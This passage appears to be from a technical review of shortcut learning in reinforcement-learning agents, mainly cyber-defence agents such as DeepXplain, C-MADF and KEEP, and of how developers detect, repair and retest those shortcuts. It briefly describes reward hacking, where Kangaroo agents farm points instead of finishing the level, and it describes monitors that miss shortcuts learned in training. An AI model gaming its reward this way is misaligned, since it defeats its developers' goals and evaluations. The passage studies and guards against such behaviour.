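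Changing the data doesn't help when the agent already does what the reward encourages. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe such a case in the video game Kangaroo. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points than the rescue. Agents therefore tended to stay on the bottom floor and fight. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the joey, their agents completed the level. An agent could in principle exploit this reward too, by waiting close to the joey, so it was important that the researchers measured completed levels and not just points.

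### Penalising reliance during training

Instead of deleting an input, a developer can train the agent not to react to it. Ross and colleagues proposed this for classifiers in 2017. In simplified form, a person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training then minimises

$$L = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i a_i \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Here *F* is the score for the decision, $a_i$ is 1 for a marked input and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model that reacts strongly to a marked input therefore receives a larger penalty.

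A model's score can depend on an input even when its gradient with respect to that input is zero. Suppose an alert is either absent (*x* = 0) or present (*x* = 1), and the score for Restore is $F = 0.7(3x^2 - 2x^3)$. The gradient is $4.2x(1-x)$, which is zero at both values, so a gradient penalty would also be zero, but the alert raises the score from 0 to 0.7. The 52-bit observations of the second CAGE challenge consist entirely of such yes-or-no inputs. A safer penalty for these inputs would use the squared difference between the scores of a counterfactual pair, because that difference is the effect the developer wants to remove.

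Phan and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepXplain*, build explanations into the training of a network defender. The defender converts logs into a graph that records, for example, which process started another or opened a connection. From this graph it estimates how far the attack has progressed, and then it chooses an action such as isolating a host. Training maximises

$$J = J_{RL} - 0.1\,\lVert \phi_{\text{policy}} - \phi_{\text{XAI}} \rVert^2 + 0.05\,\mathrm{Conf}$$

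$J_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective. The vector $\phi_{\text{policy}}$ measures how strongly each feature of the defender's internal summary affects the probability of the chosen action. The vector $\phi_{\text{XAI}}$ combines the estimated attack stage with an explanation of that estimate from a tool that finds the parts of a graph a prediction depends on. The middle term, called the alignment term, therefore penalises the defender for acting on features other than those behind its estimate of the stage. Conf, the explanation's confidence score, is higher when a few events account for most of the explanation and when the two vectors agree.

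The main baseline is DeepStage, the same defender without these terms. Risk-Aware DRL is an older design that uses a more abstract model of the attack. Each system defended a test network against attacks scripted in CALDERA, a tool for imitating attackers. The results are averages over ten runs. An attack counts as stopped if it never reaches a critical stage such as stealing data.

| Defender | Stage-weighted F1 | Attacks stopped | Explanation confidence |
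|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-Aware DRL | 0.728 | 68.5% | Not given |
| DeepStage, with explanations added after training | 0.887 | 84.7% | 0.71 |
| DeepXplain without the alignment term | 0.900 | Not given | 0.79 |
| DeepXplain without the confidence reward | 0.910 | Not given | 0.74 |
| DeepXplain | 0.915 | 89.6% | 0.86 |

The new terms seem to have changed the defender's behaviour as well as its explanations, because the defender stopped more attacks. The paper gives no spread across the ten runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Phan and Bauschert attribute the gain to a focus on causally relevant behaviour instead of spurious correlations, but their experiments did not test this.

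One problem is that the target of the alignment term comes from the model itself. Unlike the method of Ross and colleagues, DeepXplain does not have a person decide which inputs are irrelevant. Suppose the defender recognises an attack stage by a process name that only CALDERA uses. The explanation would correctly highlight that process, and the alignment term would then push the policy to rely on it more.

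The rise in explanation confidence is also weak evidence, because training rewards that score. Fidelity is more informative, since training does not reward it directly. It measures how far the model's confidence falls when the parts of the input that an explanation names are removed. Fidelity rose from 0.62 to 0.79, so the explanations probably describe the model better. But an explanation that correctly names an artefact would also get a high fidelity score.

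The evidence so far supports better explanations and a better score on familiar attacks, but not less reliance on shortcuts. The defence results come from a single test network and one attack tool, and a shortcut specific to that tool would raise the score. Matching two vectors might also raise it simply by limiting what the policy can learn. To check this, the researchers could train another defender to match explanations with their features shuffled. To test whether reliance on shortcuts changed, they could plant a process name that appears only during attacks, train DeepStage and DeepXplain on the same data, and compare how much the name alone changes each defender's actions.

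### Policies that people can read from the start

A developer can also limit the policy to concepts that people understand. Delfosse and colleagues did this for nine Atari games. Their agent lists the objects on the screen, then calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER converts it into a decision tree.

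In Pong, one agent's tree showed that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, the same shortcut that Blüml and colleagues later tested. With the opponent hidden, this agent and ordinary deep-learning agents played no better than random. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

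These agents are now outdated, but their scores suggest that a readable policy need not perform worse. The agents did at least as well as the deep-learning agents on all nine games and slightly better on five. However, the researchers removed irrelevant concepts by hand and added rewards in some games. In a skiing game, the agents reached human scores with this help but did worse than random play without it. The comparison therefore reflects the effect of human guidance as well as readability.

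It also assumes a nearly perfect list of objects, which the researchers read from the game's memory. In a real application, another neural network would usually have to produce this list, and its mistakes would be as hard to inspect as before. In a separate test, the researchers dropped 5% of objects from the list and blurred the positions. Neural-network versions of the agents coped with this in every game except Kangaroo. A network defender's equivalent of the object list is the output of its detection tools, so a developer could understand the policy fully and still not know why a tool had raised an alert.

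Behaviour trees make a different part of the agent readable. A behaviour tree is a kind of flowchart that the agent runs from the top at every step, and the success or failure of each node determines which one runs next. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, use one as a defender in the second CAGE challenge. The tree checks whether the attacker's movements call for a new strategy, then a learned policy chooses between investigating, placing a decoy and removing the intruder. Anyone can read this order, and a fixed rule places the decoys, but the tree does not explain the policy's choices. The study does not compare the defender's return with that of one without a tree, so it is unknown whether this design lowers the return.

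Samaddar and colleagues add a monitor that raises an alarm in unfamiliar situations. They recorded 10,000 episodes and stored each observation together with the action taken and the observation that followed. The monitor reports any combination that never occurred in the recordings. With familiar attackers, it raised alarms in 15 of 1,000 episodes against Meander and in one of 1,000 against B-line. When the attacker switched from Meander to B-line during an episode, the monitor raised an alarm at the next step. The defender then restored the affected host and changed its policy. The monitor is useful, but it can't detect a shortcut that worked throughout training, because the situations in which the agent uses it are all familiar.

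*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) restricts the order of a defender's actions. Its system, C-MADF, estimates a causal graph from past logs by testing which variables remain related when others stay fixed. It converts the graph into a map of permitted steps, so the defender must collect evidence after an alert before taking a countermeasure. One learned policy looks for threats and another favours caution, and a person takes over when the two policies disagree too much.

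On a laboratory dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, C-MADF wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless records, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. It also caught slightly more attacks, 96.1% against 94.1% for the best of the others. Without the causal graph, its false-alarm rate was 59.4%, far worse than any of the other detectors. This result mainly shows how much the rest of the system depends on the graph.

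The low false-alarm rate would be less impressive on a real network. The published figures imply that the test data contained about six attack records for every harmless one. If only one record in 1,000 were an attack, about 95% of alarms would be false at the same error rates, compared with about 99% for the best of the other detectors. The experiment also tested only attack detection, not whether the map of permitted steps leads to better responses.

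The graph can contain artefacts even though it is called causal. If every recorded attack came from one machine, an analyst with only the logs would have no reason to reject a link between that machine and attacks. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chance of taking a step that rests on a false link is at most ρ at any point, the expected number of such steps in an investigation of *T* steps is at most ρ*T*. With ρ = 0.02 and 50 steps, the bound is one step. But nobody knows ρ for a real network, because measuring it requires the true causal graph. People can read the map, but both policies are neural networks, which are harder to inspect. The possible stages of an investigation also come from a list written in advance, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may not suit unforeseen attacks.

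### Training a stronger attacker

Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, use a behaviour tree to train an attacker rather than to run a defender. The tree divides the attack into stages and rewards the attacker for progress through them. A developer can read what the attacker is rewarded for, but the policies on both sides are neural networks. The study is useful for a repair because it produces attackers that do not follow the familiar scripts.

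These attackers exposed a serious weakness in the winning entry of the second CAGE challenge. The entry uses a hand-written rule to choose between two policies, one trained against B-line and the other against Meander. Neither of those scripts ever disrupted the operational server. An attacker trained against this entry with the tree disrupted the server on 66% of steps, using only the original actions.

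Potteiger and colleagues also studied attackers with two new actions. One floods a host with traffic, and the other is a stealthy break-in that the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. Of the attackers they trained against KEEP, the one limited to the original actions never disrupted the server, but the one with both new actions did so on 63% of steps. For each set of actions, they then retrained KEEP against the learned attacker and the two scripted ones, B-line and Meander. Before retraining, KEEP's mean return was −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander.

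| New actions available to the attacker | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy break-in | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

With both actions available, retraining removed more than 95% of the loss against the learned attacker. KEEP lost about six more points per episode against B-line and two more against Meander, a tradeoff most developers would accept. But the retest used the same attacker that KEEP had just trained against, which is like testing a detector on its own training data. KEEP may have learned that attacker's particular behavior, as earlier defenders learned Meander's. A better test would train a new attacker against the retrained KEEP and measure how much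 damage it could do.

### Rechecking the repair

After the repair, the developer first repeats the test that exposed the fault. In the earlier example, an alert on an office machine raised the Restore rate by 13 percentage points over 200 counterfactual pairs. Suppose the repaired agent chooses Restore only with the alert in six pairs and only without it in five. The estimated effect is then 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 4. The developer can rule out the original effect, but not an effect of three points. About 2,100 pairs would narrow the margin to one point either way, if the agent's decisions still differed in the same share of pairs. The developer should decide before the test how large an effect is acceptable, because no number of pairs can show that the effect is exactly zero.

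Next, the developer has to look for substitute shortcuts by extracting a new tree from the repaired agent, as Beltiukov and colleagues did in every round, and running new counterfactual pairs on any odd inputs the tree contains. The developer should also test inputs that were strongly correlated with the old artefact, even if the tree does not use them. Pairs in which only the real evidence changes are also needed, because an agent that no longer restores any servers would pass every test for the shortcut but fail on these pairs. Finally, the developer should test the agent on a network or against an attacker that was not used in the repair.

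A single repaired agent may also have avoided the shortcut by luck. KEEP's return varied widely when Rice and colleagues retrained it from different seeds, and reliance on an artefact could vary as much. If a third of training runs with the repair still produced the fault, one agent would pass the test two times in three, but five agents would all pass only 13% of the time. The developer should therefore retrain several agents with the repair and several without it. If some of the unrepaired agents also lack the fault, a few clean runs with the repair are weak evidence that it worked.

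The case then becomes a regression test, which the developer repeats after every change to the agent, the training data, the simulator or the detection tools. For a language-model agent, this includes the supplier's updates to the model. The saved test should contain the counterfactual pairs, the largest acceptable effect, the seeds and the software versions. Ideally, it also includes the code that generates the pairs, because a change to the network can make old observations impossible. The pairs must stay out of the training data, or the agent could learn the right answers to them and keep the shortcut everywhere else.
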